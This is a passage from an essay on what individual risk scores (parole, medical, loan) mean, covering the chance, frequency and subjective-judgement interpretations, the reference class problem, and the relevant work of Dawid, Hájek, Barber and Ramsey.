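| No job, does not drink heavily | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |
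| No job, drinks heavily | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |

A man who has a job and drinks heavily scores 0.40, then 0.10, then 0.82. Each score is the correct value of P(Y=1 | X=x) for a different choice of X. The scores improve on average, with the expected squared error falling from 0.24 to 0.15 and then to 0.09, but this man's score first moved far away from its final value.

A score based on a limited record is therefore an average of the chances of the people who share that record. It equals each person's true chance only if the record omits nothing that would make their chances differ. Lewis's chance is also a conditional probability, but it is conditional on the whole history of the world up to now and on the laws that relate chances to history.

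As the developer adds features, the groups shrink until each man is alone in his group. The frequency of reoffending in a group of one is always 0 or 1. This does not show that his chance was 0 or 1, because a man with a chance of 0.6 also either reoffends or does not.

### Whether more information settles the number

Dawid considers the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next 12 months. We could look at the death rate among people of Sam's age, then among those who also share his smoking habits, and so on. If the rate approached a limit as we added more characteristics, Dawid would call that limit Sam's "deep" risk. A believer in individual chances can hope that such a limit exists.

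Dawid sees no clear reason why Sam's probability of dying should settle as more details are added, and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because each added detail leaves fewer people who match Sam, until only Sam is left. Even a coin toss is a doubtful case. Given the positions and momenta of the molecules in the thumb, the coin, the table and the air, the result might be perfectly predictable, and the deep probability would then be 0 or 1. Dawid has some sympathy for the reply that "appropriate" information was never meant to go that deep, and that given such information the probability of heads might settle somewhere in between. But he finds the reply vague, and he argues that even if it worked for coins, it would not show that Sam has a deep risk of dying.

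Gambling probably makes chances between 0 and 1 look more objective than they are. Höltgen and Williamson quote the philosopher Michael Strevens, who says that gambling probabilities stay stable when we learn more, which gives them "the appearance of objectivity". This stability has limits. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* recounts how Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted roulette better than the usual odds, and used it successfully in casinos. Scores for people are much less stable, as with the man whose score went from 0.40 to 0.10 to 0.82.

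Many philosophers, including Popper and Lewis, think that if the world is deterministic, there are no chances between 0 and 1. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* illustrates this with a coin toss, where the chance of heads is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it does not. The chance view would then give the same result as the outcome view for everyone, and a score of 0.4 would be false of every man who received it.

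Physics may not be deterministic. Lewis thought that coin tosses involve genuine chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance between the coin and the air. Höltgen and Williamson reply that quantum mechanics is compatible with determinism, and that an indeterministic world would not help this view much. The quantum probability of heads might be above one half on one toss and below it on the next because of tiny differences in conditions. Nobody could measure all those conditions or do the calculation, so a risk score cannot be an estimate of such a probability in any useful sense.

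### Chance at a higher level of description

Some philosophers, including Strevens, argue that events can have chances between zero and one even if physics is deterministic, because chance depends on the level at which we describe an event. A coin toss described in everyday terms can have a one-half chance of landing heads even if the exact motion of every molecule fixes the result.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, give this idea a formal model. They take a system whose state at each moment is a real number and which follows one of five deterministic paths. When they round each number to the nearest integer, the five paths are identical up to time 9 and then diverge. Someone who knows the system's complete past up to time 9, but only in integers, cannot tell what comes next. Laws stated in integers could therefore give each branch a chance strictly between 0 and 1. List and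 Pivato consider it a category mistake to object that the exact number determines what comes next, because the objection mixes two levels of description.

They also consider a probability purely a matter of ignorance if it becomes 0 or 1 once we know the complete history at the level in question. Halfway through a recording of an old football match, we might give our team a 2/3 probability of winning, but anyone who knew the history of football would know the result. Even complete knowledge of that history would not tell us who will win tomorrow's match.

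For parole, the natural level is the ordinary description of people by their jobs, friends, habits and choices. Perhaps a man's complete history at that level leaves open whether he will reoffend, in which case he has a chance of reoffending even in a deterministic world. But a model's record contains only a few facts from that level. Having a job is the same kind of fact as having a conviction, so learning about the job can move the prediction from 0.4 to 0.1 without mixing levels. At least part of the 0.4 reflected ignorance of such facts. The argument may show that the man has a chance of reoffending, but it doesn't show that the model's score equals that chance.

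The developer could respond that the recorded features form a level of their own, at which the man's chance really is 0.4. But List and Pivato require each level to have laws that determine the chances there, and age and convictions are unlikely to have such laws. If 600 of the 1,000 men had jobs instead of 500, and the rates were still 0.1 for men with jobs and 0.7 for men without, the score for the same ages and convictions would be 0.34, so a change in the local labour market would change the supposed law.

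With illness, several levels of description seem equally legitimate. An oncologist can describe a tumour by its size and stage or by the mutations in its cells. List and Pivato accept that each level has its own distinction between chance and ignorance, so a patient could have an objective chance of relapse of 0.4 at the level of size and stage and another of 0.9 at the level of cells. "Her chance of relapse is 0.4" would then be neither true nor false until someone specified a level. Dawid advises using the more detailed information when we have it, and a patient deciding about chemotherapy would surely agree. But if she should always prefer the more detailed number, it is hard to see why the less detailed one should count as her chance.

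### What data can show about the probability

A more modest aim is to learn P(Y=1 | X=x) from data, without asking whether it is anyone's chance. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that even this can be impossible. Suppose a researcher has records of past cases and wants to give each new person an interval that contains their P(Y=1 | X=x). The intervals should succeed, say, 90 percent of the time on average over new people, whatever the true distribution is, so the researcher may not assume anything about how risk varies with the features. The main results assume that no exact combination of features has positive probability, as would be the case if one feature were measured with unlimited precision.

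Barber proves that any procedure with this guarantee must produce intervals that also contain the new person's actual outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90 percent of the time. Comparing two worlds shows why. In the first, everybody has a probability of 0.5. In the second, half the people are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, with no pattern in who is which. Because no combination of features appears twice, the records from the two worlds look the same. In the second world, each person's probability equals their outcome, so an interval is correct only if it contains that outcome. The researcher can't tell which world the data came from, so the intervals have to be just as wide in the first.

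This sets a minimum for the average length of the intervals, which more data do not lower. For 90 percent coverage, the minimum is 0.9 if everybody's probability is 0.5, and 0.875 if it is 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Short intervals are possible where the outcome is nearly certain either way. For example, if everybody's probability is 0.01, the minimum is 0.05.

The assumption about repeated values matters because two people with identical features and different outcomes would show that the features do not determine the outcome. A profile like the Dutch one for student grants puts students into a limited number of categories with many people in each, so the researcher can estimate P(Y=1 | X=x) accurately by counting. But with so few features, this probability is an average over people who may differ widely. A richer record brings the probability closer to the individual's chance, but fewer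 people share the same features, so the probability is harder to estimate from the data alone.

Researchers usually handle this by assuming that similar people have similar probabilities. Barber notes that standard methods then give accurate estimates, but lose their guarantees if the assumption is wrong. These methods can also need very large amounts of data. Under a common version of the assumption, the error from averaging over a person's nearest neighbours shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of past cases and d the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many cases.

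### Learning without a true distribution

Models trained on data about past people often make good predictions about new ones. The usual explanation is that both groups come from the same probability distribution. Höltgen and Williamson argue that this explanation is unnecessary, and they prove a version of a classical theorem that uses only a finite population. If they are right, the success of machine learning does not by itself show that true probabilities exist.

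Suppose a developer trains a model on l people from a population and leaves out k others, where k is at least as large as l. The theorem concerns the share of all possible training sets for which some model in the family has an error rate on the people left out that differs from its training error rate by more than ε. Provided that l is greater than 2/ε, this share is below

9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l/4)

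where h is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. For rules that separate people by a straight line through two features, h is 3. With 100,000 people in the training set and ε at 0.05, fewer than one possible training set in 100 billion would be so misleading. The result comes from counting the ways to divide up a group of actual people, and it makes no reference to a distribution behind them.

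The theorem doesn't imply that any particular training set is typical. In practice, developers train models on people from the past and predict for people in the future, and that split isn't random. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that prediction requires some reason to believe that the unseen people resemble those in the data, but they object to assuming a stable distribution by default because this hides the need for such a reason.

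Höltgen and Williamson also argue that "the true distribution" is not well defined for people. Suppose it means the full set of records for a whole population over some period. Among millions of borrowers, only three might share a profile that includes a very high income, and two of them might happen to default. The true probability of default for that profile would then be 2/3, but it would be foolish to refuse such people loans on that basis. That number would also depend on whether the period was ten years or twenty. In an experiment with US census data on income, Höltgen and Williamson trained some models on data from 2017 alone and others on data from 2014 to 2017. The choice of period made little difference to accuracy, but for about a tenth of the people in the 2018 data, the predictions of the well-tuned models differed by at least 10 percent.

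Lewis would not have accepted that the three borrowers each had a 2/3 chance of default. He distinguished chance from frequency, and two of three people can easily default when each has a much lower chance of doing so. The example therefore counts against identifying true probabilities with frequencies in a population, but not against identifying them with chances in Lewis's sense.

Lewis also explained how we can learn about chances from frequencies. After many tosses, someone who was unsure of a coin's chance of landing heads should become confident that the chance is close to the observed frequency. But his calculation assumes that the tosses are independent and that the chance is the same on each one. People on parole differ from one another, so the frequency among them is good evidence only about their average chance.

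Dawid says that nobody should judge his forecasts by how close they come to people's objective risks, because nobody knows those risks and because "there are no such things". Someone who believes objective risks exist can reject the second reason, but still cannot check a person's score against that person's risk.

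## The view that a score states how often something happens in a group

Someone who doubts that individual risks exist can still believe in frequencies, because frequencies can be counted. On the frequency view, a score of 0.35 for a prisoner means that 35 percent of people like him in certain stated respects reoffend. The score is true if the share is 35 percent and false otherwise. Whether he reoffends has little effect on whether the score is true, since he is at most one person in the count.

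The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is a 12-item test that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. Its developers followed 618 people, and 41 of the 116 in category five, or 35 percent, committed another violent act. Dawid calls such a figure an enumerative probability, the relative frequency of an attribute in a specified set of individuals. If a court is told that a new prisoner in category five has a 35 percent risk, that figure is the frequency among the 116 people already studied. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, call it an "individualized" risk rather than an individual one. Everyone in the category gets the same number, even if their own risks differ.

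The number could describe either of two groups. It is true of the 116 people in the study, but the new prisoner is not one of them. He does belong to the group of everyone who would ever land in category five, but the 116 are only a sample of that group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the larger group's share runs from 27 to 44 percent. (A method for calculating such intervals should capture the true share in 95 percent of samples.) The distinction between the sample and the larger group matters most in small categories. All nine people in category nine reoffended, but when Imrey and Dawid fitted a logistic regression to all nine categories together, it gave an interval of 76 to 89 percent for category nine. A score of 0.85 is false of those nine people, but it may well be closer than 1 to the true share in the larger group.

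The frequency view can explain some cases that rival views have trouble with. In the earlier example, a man's score went from 0.40 to 0.10 to 0.82 as a developer added facts about his job and his drinking. On the chance view, at most one of these numbers was his chance. On the frequency view, all three were true, because each described a different group. But a parole board has to decide about one man, and the frequency view doesn't settle which number it should use.

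### Venn, Reichenbach and Salmon

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. In his example, nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics could be true at once. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, and Venn asked whether we should advise him to go.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who thought all probabilities are frequencies, named this the problem of the reference class. In 1949 he advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. He also thought a statement about the probability of a single event has only a "fictitious" meaning, which we transfer to it from the statement about the class because doing so helps us act. Richard von Mises, another frequentist, rejected this transfer and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one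 person.

Reichenbach's advice asks for a narrow group and reliable statistics, but narrower groups usually give less certain estimates because they contain fewer people. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 men with the same age and convictions reoffended, giving a confidence interval of 37 to 43 percent. Of the 50 who had a job and drank heavily, 41 reoffended, and the interval widens to 69 to 90 percent. If five of those 50 were also left-handed and four of the five reoffended, the interval would run from 38 to 96 percent.

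Some classes also can't be ranked by narrowness. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) describes a case in which we have reliable data on men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and on men with dark hair. Both classes are narrower than the class of all men, but neither contains the other, so a heavy man with dark hair has no narrowest class with reliable data.

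The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed a different test in 1971. A property is statistically relevant to an outcome if the outcome's frequency among people who have the property differs from its frequency in the class as a whole. Salmon called a class homogeneous if no relevant property divides it, and advised using the broadest homogeneous class. In the example, having a job is relevant to reoffending because 10 percent of people with jobs reoffend, compared with 40 percent of the whole class. Left-handedness probably isn't relevant, so a developer following this advice would not divide the class by it.

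Salmon's rule explains why we should divide a class and when we should stop, but it depends heavily on which properties count. "Is going to reoffend" would divide any class, so he had to exclude properties of that sort. If every other property counts, known or unknown, then in a deterministic world the only homogeneous classes are those in which everyone has the outcome or nobody does. The frequency view would then agree with the outcome view about each person. If only known properties count, the right class changes whenever somebody learns something relevant. For example, the 500 men with jobs stop being a homogeneous class once a researcher learns that the drinkers among them reoffend at a different rate.

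### Alfred at the rodeo

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the problem famous among lawyers in 1977 with a rodeo example. Of 1,000 spectators, only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. For any spectator, the frequency of not having paid is 0.501. On the frequency view, that score is true of all 1,000 spectators, but the label "did not pay", which a threshold of one half would give each of them, is false of the 499 who paid. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, points out that the same reasoning would let the organisers win a claim against every spectator.

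The philosopher Renée Bolinger has a variant in which one spectator, Alfred, belongs to several classes.

| Class to which Alfred belongs | People | Paid | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |

Nine former scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so at least one Canadian former scout paid. If Alfred is the only Canadian former scout at the rodeo, he must have paid, although the example is meant to leave this open. Changing the number of payers from 10 to 11 restores the puzzle, because the counts then no longer settle whether he paid and the first share still rounds to 0.99.

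All three shares are then true, and none of the rules determines whether to use 0.10 or 0.33. The scouts and the Canadians are each narrower groups than the attendees, but neither contains the other. Under Salmon's rule, we would probably use the class of Canadian former scouts, whose only member is Alfred.

We could combine the figures instead of choosing between them. If being Canadian is unrelated to having been a scout, both among those who paid and among those who did not, the probability that Alfred did not pay is about 0.0006. This is far below all three shares in the table because each fact is strong evidence that he paid, and the two together are stronger evidence. But nobody can check the assumption by counting Canadian scouts, and without it the probability could be almost anything.

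### Hájek's extension to every interpretation

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that replacing frequencies with another account of probability does not avoid the reference class problem, because every major interpretation either faces it or gives no guidance.

The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so its result depends on how we divide up the cases. In Dawid's example of two coin tosses, we can list three outcomes (no heads, one head, two heads) or four (by keeping track of the order), so the probability of two heads is 1/3 or 1/4. Nothing in the classical theory favours one list over the other. Logical probabilities similarly depend on the evidence we include. Propensities depend on the set-up, which differs between a prisoner who goes home to his family and one who goes to a hostel.

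Subjectivists can avoid the reference class problem because they treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, or credence, rather than a frequency in a class. Bruno de Finetti, the most radical of them, required only that a person's credences be consistent with one another. On his account, you may be 99 percent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided that you are 1 percent sure that it won't. But a doctor has no reason to be guided by such credences. Requiring credences to match known frequencies would bring the problem back, because we would have to say which frequencies.

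Hájek separated the problem into two questions. The metaphysical question is whether there is any such thing as the probability that Alfred did not pay. The epistemological question is which of the many available probabilities someone who has to act should use. He answered the metaphysical question by treating all probabilities as conditional. He proposed starting with conditional probabilities, whereas textbooks usually start with unconditional ones and define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. On his view, "the probability that Alfred did not pay" is incomplete, like "the distance from London". "Given that he attended, 0.99" and "given that he was a scout, 0.10" are both complete, and they do not conflict.

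The frequency view treats a score as a claim about a group, which explains how a score can be true or false without being the only correct score for a person. It also means that many real scores are incomplete. The 26 percent from the Classification of Violence Risk, for example, is given for a named person without specifying a group, so there is no frequency to check it against.

Hájek accepted that his proposal leaves the epistemological question open. Knowing that the probabilities 0.99 and 0.10 are both true, each given its own condition, does not help the rodeo organisers decide whether to sue Alfred.

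### The heroin Charles Shonubi carried

An American court faced that question in *United States v. Shonubi*. Officers arrested Charles Shonubi at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York on 10 December 1991 with just over 427 grams of heroin. Evidence showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips from Nigeria, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried on all eight. The trial court first multiplied the amount from the last trip by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms. The appeal court threw out the sentence because the estimate lacked "specific evidence".

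The prosecution then estimated Shonubi's loads from those of 117 Nigerian smugglers whom officers had caught at the same airport between his first and last trips. The appeal court rejected this too. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, sentenced Shonubi for the last trip alone, and protested that the specific evidence rule had no legal basis.

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson pointed out in 2001 that Shonubi also belonged to the class of airline passengers and, because of his day job, to the class of toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge. Either class would have given an estimate close to zero. These classes look absurd because everyone in court knew that he had smuggled heroin, but that judgement about relevance cannot be made from the statistics alone. The court could also have sensibly used all smugglers at the airport, whatever their nationality, or Nigerian smugglers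 at every airport.

Shonubi's case is simpler than a parole prediction in one respect, because he had carried a definite number of grams on each trip. The estimate of his total was therefore true or false regardless of which class the prosecution used, and the choice of class affected only the quality of the evidence for it. But when the output is itself a probability, as with Alfred's 0.99 and 0.10, on the frequency view the class is part of what the score means.

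The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts should treat the choice of class as a problem of statistical model selection. Each class corresponds to a model that uses some features and ignores others, and statisticians can compare these models with measures such as the Akaike information criterion. This is twice the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, minus twice the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower values are better. A model that divides people more finely always fits past data at least as well as a coarser one, so the first term adds a penalty for the extra quantities it estimates.

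Suppose that 80 of 200 parolees reoffended. A model that gives all of them a probability of 0.40 has an Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 271.2, and lower values are better. Of the 100 parolees with jobs, 25 reoffended, compared with 55 of the 100 without. A model with a separate rate for each group has an AIC of 254.1, so it is worth dividing them by employment. Dividing them by eye colour instead, with 42 reoffending in one half and 38 in the other, gives 272.9. This is worse than not dividing them, although the fit is slightly closer, because AIC penalizes the extra rate.

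Cheng thought the method especially suitable for trials, because a court needs to compare only the classes the two sides propose. The method would probably have eliminated the toll collectors. But the criterion favours classes that predict well on average across everyone in the data, so it can select one that is wrong for an unusual defendant. It also cannot compare classes on which nobody has data, and those are often the ones that matter, as with Canadian scouts. Kotsoglou thinks the approach misses the point of the appeal court's rule. In his view, a demand for specific evidence reflects the value a legal system places on personal autonomy, and no statistical method can meet that demand. He also would not narrow the class until only the defendant is left, because a class with one member cannot support a generalisation.

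### A margin of error for one person

Researchers have also disputed whether group frequencies are precise enough to use on individuals. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke, who work in forensic psychology, published two confidence intervals for each VRAG category, one for the group and one for the individual. For category five, the group interval was 27 to 44 percent and the individual interval was 3 to 91 percent. They concluded that the errors for individuals made the test results "virtually meaningless".

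Both intervals come from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share θ of n people had the outcome, the ends of the interval are

[θ + z²/2n ± z·√(θ(1−θ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With θ at 0.35 and n at 116, the result is 0.27 to 0.44. For the individual interval, Hart and his colleagues kept θ at 0.35 and set n to 1.

Imrey and Dawid object that the second calculation describes an impossible study, in which 0.35 of one person reoffends. The formula fails even with a real observation of one person. If that person's risk is 20 percent, the supposed 95 percent interval contains it only 80 percent of the time. Their main objection is that reducing n does not turn a claim about a group into a claim about a person. The data contain only one outcome for each offender, so they cannot show how much risks vary within a category.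 Nobody can therefore calculate how far one offender's risk lies from the group's, so no interval exists for that offender, not even a very wide one.

Repeated observations of one person would help distinguish her risk from that of others in her group. If someone has frequent migraines, a doctor can use her history to compare her with patients who have the same recorded characteristics. Imrey and Dawid mention researchers who held weekly interviews with 132 mentally ill people at high risk of violence, which could reveal differences between people whom a risk tool puts in the same category. But a parole board cannot repeatedly release the same man to see how often he reoffends.

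Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) replied to other critics in *Authors' reply*, admitting that their use of the formula had problems. They blamed the tests' developers, whose methods they said had left no proper way to evaluate the tests. They also insisted that precision in individual cases matters because the tests inform life-and-death decisions.

Their original article also explained the idea with a card game. A player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the probability of winning is 75 percent. Over 10,000 deals the interval for the share of wins is 74 to 76 percent, and for a single deal it is 12 to 99 percent. The Royal Statistical Society's *Algorithms in the Justice System* (2018) replies that the example confuses uncertainty about an event with uncertainty about its probability. The player cannot know whether he will win the next deal, but the rules fix the probability at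 exactly 75 percent. The relevant comparison is with a bent coin, whose probability of landing heads we can estimate very precisely after enough tosses, though we still cannot say how it will land next time.

Karl Hanson and Philip Howard had pointed out in 2010 that an interval meant to cover 95 percent of the possible results for one person must contain both 0 and 1 whenever the person's probability is between 0.05 and 0.95, because 0 and 1 are the only possible results. They imagined a test that sorts offenders perfectly into a group with a 94 percent chance of reoffending and a group with a 6 percent chance. Such a test would be a great advance, but the individual intervals for the two groups would be identical.

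The critics are right about the statistics, but part of the dispute was about what makes a prediction true or false. Hart and his colleagues thought that frequencies make no sense for an individual, who either will or will not be violent, and they dismissed propensities as a "metaphysical abstraction". For them, an individual prediction could be right or wrong only in the way that the outcome view allows, and 35 percent is a poor guide to a yes or a no. Imrey and Dawid accept that the numbers themselves describe groups, writing that "actuarial risks are all group risks". They think the phrase "her risk" is misleading because it assigns the group's risk to the offender. They also argue that a court can reduce violence by treating high-risk and low-risk groups differently, even if it never learns whose violence it prevented.

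### Whether deep networks escape the problem

Deep neural networks pass a person's features through many layers of weighted sums, often with more adjustable weights than there are past cases. Buchholz argues that in some settings they can meet all of Reichenbach's and Salmon's requirements. A record with thousands of features corresponds to a very narrow class, and a huge number of records makes the estimates reliable. Overfitting, in which a model memorises past cases and then predicts new ones badly, usually prevents a model from achieving both, but some deep networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Buchholz connects this with homogeneity, in the sense that adding more features would not change the prediction much.

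He limits the claim to certain problems with very rich data, and to choosing a good prediction rather than finding a person's probability. The claim is plausible within those limits. If a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs, the pixels nearly determine the answer, so almost any sensible class of similar pictures gives the same result. Parole records are different because men with the same long record can later behave differently. A network that fits such data perfectly outputs 1 for each man in the data who reoffended and 0 for each who did not, which are outcomes, not frequencies. And when a record is so detailed that nobody else shares it, there is no group whose frequency the score could give, unless the network's own measure of similarity defines the group.

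Somebody must also choose the training data. Every estimate from a network trained on Nigerian smugglers at one airport would depend on that choice, as the prosecution's figures did in Shonubi's case. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert offer a different kind of answer for models that score many people at once. When two models disagree about some people, the outcomes for those people can show that at least one model is wrong. The philosopher Lily Hu uses the reference class problem to criticize calibration, which also depends on how we group people.

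### A doctor's credence

Doctors meet the problem whenever they apply the results of a trial or survey to a patient. Suppose that 3 percent of a population have a heart attack within ten years. Jonathan Fuller, who prefers credences to propensities for individual patients, argued in 2020 that this figure is probably not any particular patient's propensity, because rates in common subgroups vary from under 1 percent to over 50 percent. If the 3 percent is all a doctor knows, she should be 3 percent confident that the patient will have a heart attack. If she knows more, she can adjust the number using her clinical judgement, without claiming to have found a propensity.

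Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, accepts most of this but denies that it solves anything. The patient may have diabetes, smoke and be an athlete. Each fact puts her in a class with its own rate, but the doctor has no data on people with all three. Calling the final number a credence does not help the doctor reach it. In Devanesan's example, a patient takes two drugs. Trials may have measured the effect of each drug alone, but together the effects might add up, cancel out or cause harm. He argues that if nobody knows how the drugs interact, the doctor has no rational credence to adopt.

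That last step seems too strong. A doctor who knows nothing about the interaction can still think harm less likely than a modest benefit, perhaps because of experience with similar drugs, and she has to decide on a prescription in any case. Devanesan grants that people form reasonable credences from mixed evidence all the time. But he is right that Fuller, in appealing to clinical judgement, does not explain how to weigh one class against another. Devanesan wants credences to track the patient's propensity, which brings back the problem of knowing what that propensity is.

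The doctor in Fuller's example can truthfully tell a patient that 3 percent of the people in a survey had a heart attack. If she then says "your risk is 8 percent" because the patient smokes and has diabetes, there may be no group in which anyone has counted 8 heart attacks per 100 people. A colleague with the same file might say 6 percent, and it is hard to find a fact about the patient that would make one of the two figures wrong.

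## The view that a score is a judgement with no truth value

If no fact about the patient settles whether her risk is 6 or 8 percent, perhaps neither doctor was stating a fact. On the judgement view, a probability expresses how confident somebody is, and confidence can be sensible or foolish without being true or false. Three days after announcing that American troops had killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama told an interviewer that it had been "still a 55/45 situation". Dawid lists this among his examples of puzzling probabilities. Nobody had counted how often such raids find their target, and bin Laden was either in the house or not. The 55 percent makes most sense as an expression of how far Obama was prepared to rely on bin Laden being there.

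On this view, ordinary statements can still be true or false. "Bin Laden is in the house" was true, and "Obama was 55 percent confident" may also have been true, as a statement about Obama. But giving the number 55 percent expresses confidence without describing it, roughly as saying "ouch" expresses pain.

### Odds as a measure of belief

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed this view independently, within a few years of each other. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey argued against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that a logical relation between evidence and conclusion fixes how strongly a reasonable person should believe the conclusion. On Keynes's view, a risk score would be correct when it matched that relation. Ramsey could not perceive any such relations, and he suspected that nobody else could, because people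 agree on so few of them. Nobody claims to know what probability "that is blue" gives to "this is red", although such simple pairs ought to be the easiest.

Ramsey looked instead at what believers do. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right but could cross the fields to ask somebody. The more confident he is, the shorter the detour he will make. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 10 units more to him than reaching the wrong one, and he would give up at most 3 units to make the detour. His degree of belief that he is on the right road is then 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Ramsey thought that bets measure belief in the same way, but less exactly, because people differ in how much they enjoy gambling, an extra pound matters less to the rich, and the offer of a bet may change the person's opinion.

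De Finetti's *On the Probability Concept* (1933) builds the theory on bets. If you would buy or sell a ticket for 30 lire that pays 100 lire if an event happens, your betting ratio for the event is 0.30. Suppose a man's ratios for a team winning, drawing and losing are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. An opponent can buy all three tickets from him for 90 lire and is certain to collect 100. If his ratios are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent can sell him the three tickets for 110 lire and pay out only 100. The man avoids a sure loss only if his ratios add up to 1.

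De Finetti compared the formal theory of probability with logic, which tells us that if Socrates is a tree and all trees are snakes, then Socrates is a snake, but leaves us to decide whether Socrates is a tree. A claim about Socrates is true or false, however, whereas he thought a probability was neither, because it has "always and only a subjective meaning". In his view, if everybody gives heads on a fair coin a probability of one half, it is because the reasons are so obvious that all sensible people accept them.

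In the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability* (reprinted with a commentary in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*), de Finetti compared the belief in objective probabilities to the belief in fairies and witches. On his view, a probability expresses uncertainty, whether about the future, a forgotten past or a digit of π that we could calculate but have not. The view therefore has an advantage with scores about present facts, such as 0.8 for a tumour in a scan. Such a score cannot be a true chance on Lewis's account, but it is as legitimate an expression of uncertainty as a forecast.

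The statistician Harold Jeffreys seems to have disagreed with de Finetti about mathematics. He held that, given the rules of mathematics, the 10,000th digit of e is either certainly a 5 or certainly not, even if nobody has calculated it. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, the psychologist who wrote the commentary, sides with de Finetti and asks why we must take all of mathematics into account for the digit when we may ignore the physics of a coin toss.

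### Cain's parole

Dawid applies the view to Cain, an imaginary prisoner who is up for parole. If Dawid were asked for the risk that Cain will commit a violent act within 24 months of release, he would consider everything he knows about Cain and other people, then state the odds at which he would bet on it.

Group frequencies still matter to him because of a theorem that de Finetti proved in 1937. Suppose an assessor knows nothing that distinguishes Cain from the other men in his risk category, so she would be just as confident in any pattern of offences if the men changed places. Statisticians call the men exchangeable for her. For an unlimited series of such men, the theorem shows that she must expect the share who reoffend to settle at some limit, and that if she learned this limit she would have to adopt it as her probability for each man. Someone who denies that objective risks exist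 can therefore still give Cain a probability of 0.35 because 35 percent of such men reoffend.

This works only while the assessor knows of no relevant differences. If she learns that Cain has threatened his former partner, he is no longer exchangeable with the others, and the 35 percent informs her judgement but does not determine it. Ramsey described the same problem in a note from 1928. He knows the death rate for men of 60, but all 20 of the red-haired 60-year-olds he has known lived to 70. To decide what to expect of another red-haired man of 60, he can only "put the evidence before me, and let it act on my mind".

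Dawid considers the objection that a parole board wants to know Cain's risk and has no reason to care about Dawid's own odds. He answers that the board can use calibration tests to check his whole record of forecasts against what happened. The board should discount what he says about Cain if his forecasts have been poorly calibrated, but it can have "some limited confidence" in his number if they have passed the tests.

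Ramsey had already separated the two kinds of assessment. He wrote that we can judge a single opinion only as true or false, but we can judge a habit of forming opinions by how often it leads to truth. If someone always becomes confident that a toadstool is unwholesome on seeing that it is yellow, the best degree of confidence for him is the share of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The frequency view would give the same number, but on that view the frequency makes the score true, whereas Ramsey used it to grade the habit. The grade doesn't transfer to each case, since an assessor with an excellent record may still have badly misjudged Cain.

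Because a record is easier to check when the forecasts use fewer details, Dawid suggests that courts might restrict assessors to a short list of characteristics, which a statute could specify. The forecasts would be less incisive, but courts would have more reason to trust them.

### Scores without a believer

Interpreting a score as betting odds makes more sense for a human assessor than for a logistic regression, which has no desires and so no willingness to bet. Treating the agency that uses the model as the bettor may not solve this, because its staff may have no opinion about Cain beyond the model's score.

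The computer scientist Benedikt Höltgen (2026) avoids this difficulty in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. He agrees with de Finetti that there are no true probabilities to discover, but he does not define probabilities as degrees of belief. He argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of an abstraction and a predictor. The abstraction is a selection of facts that represents the situation, and the predictor is a function that turns the abstraction into a number. For Jolie, the abstraction was "woman with this mutation" and the predictor was presumably a table of past cases. The account also covers dice in a casino. A player who rolls an eight-sided and a twenty-sided die assumes that both are symmetrical, ignores the table and the croupier, and calculates a probability of 1/160 for any particular pair of faces.

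Why trust numbers that people construct? Höltgen answers with a result about forecasts that are calibrated in his broad sense, adding up to the number of events that occur. Suppose each event i has a forecast pᵢ, and you receive utility uᵢ(1) if it occurs and uᵢ(0) if it does not. Utility is a numerical measure of how much you value a result. If the forecasts are calibrated on every set of events with the same uᵢ(1), and on every set with the same uᵢ(0), then

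Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)]

where yᵢ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The left side is the total utility you actually receive and the right side is the total you predicted.

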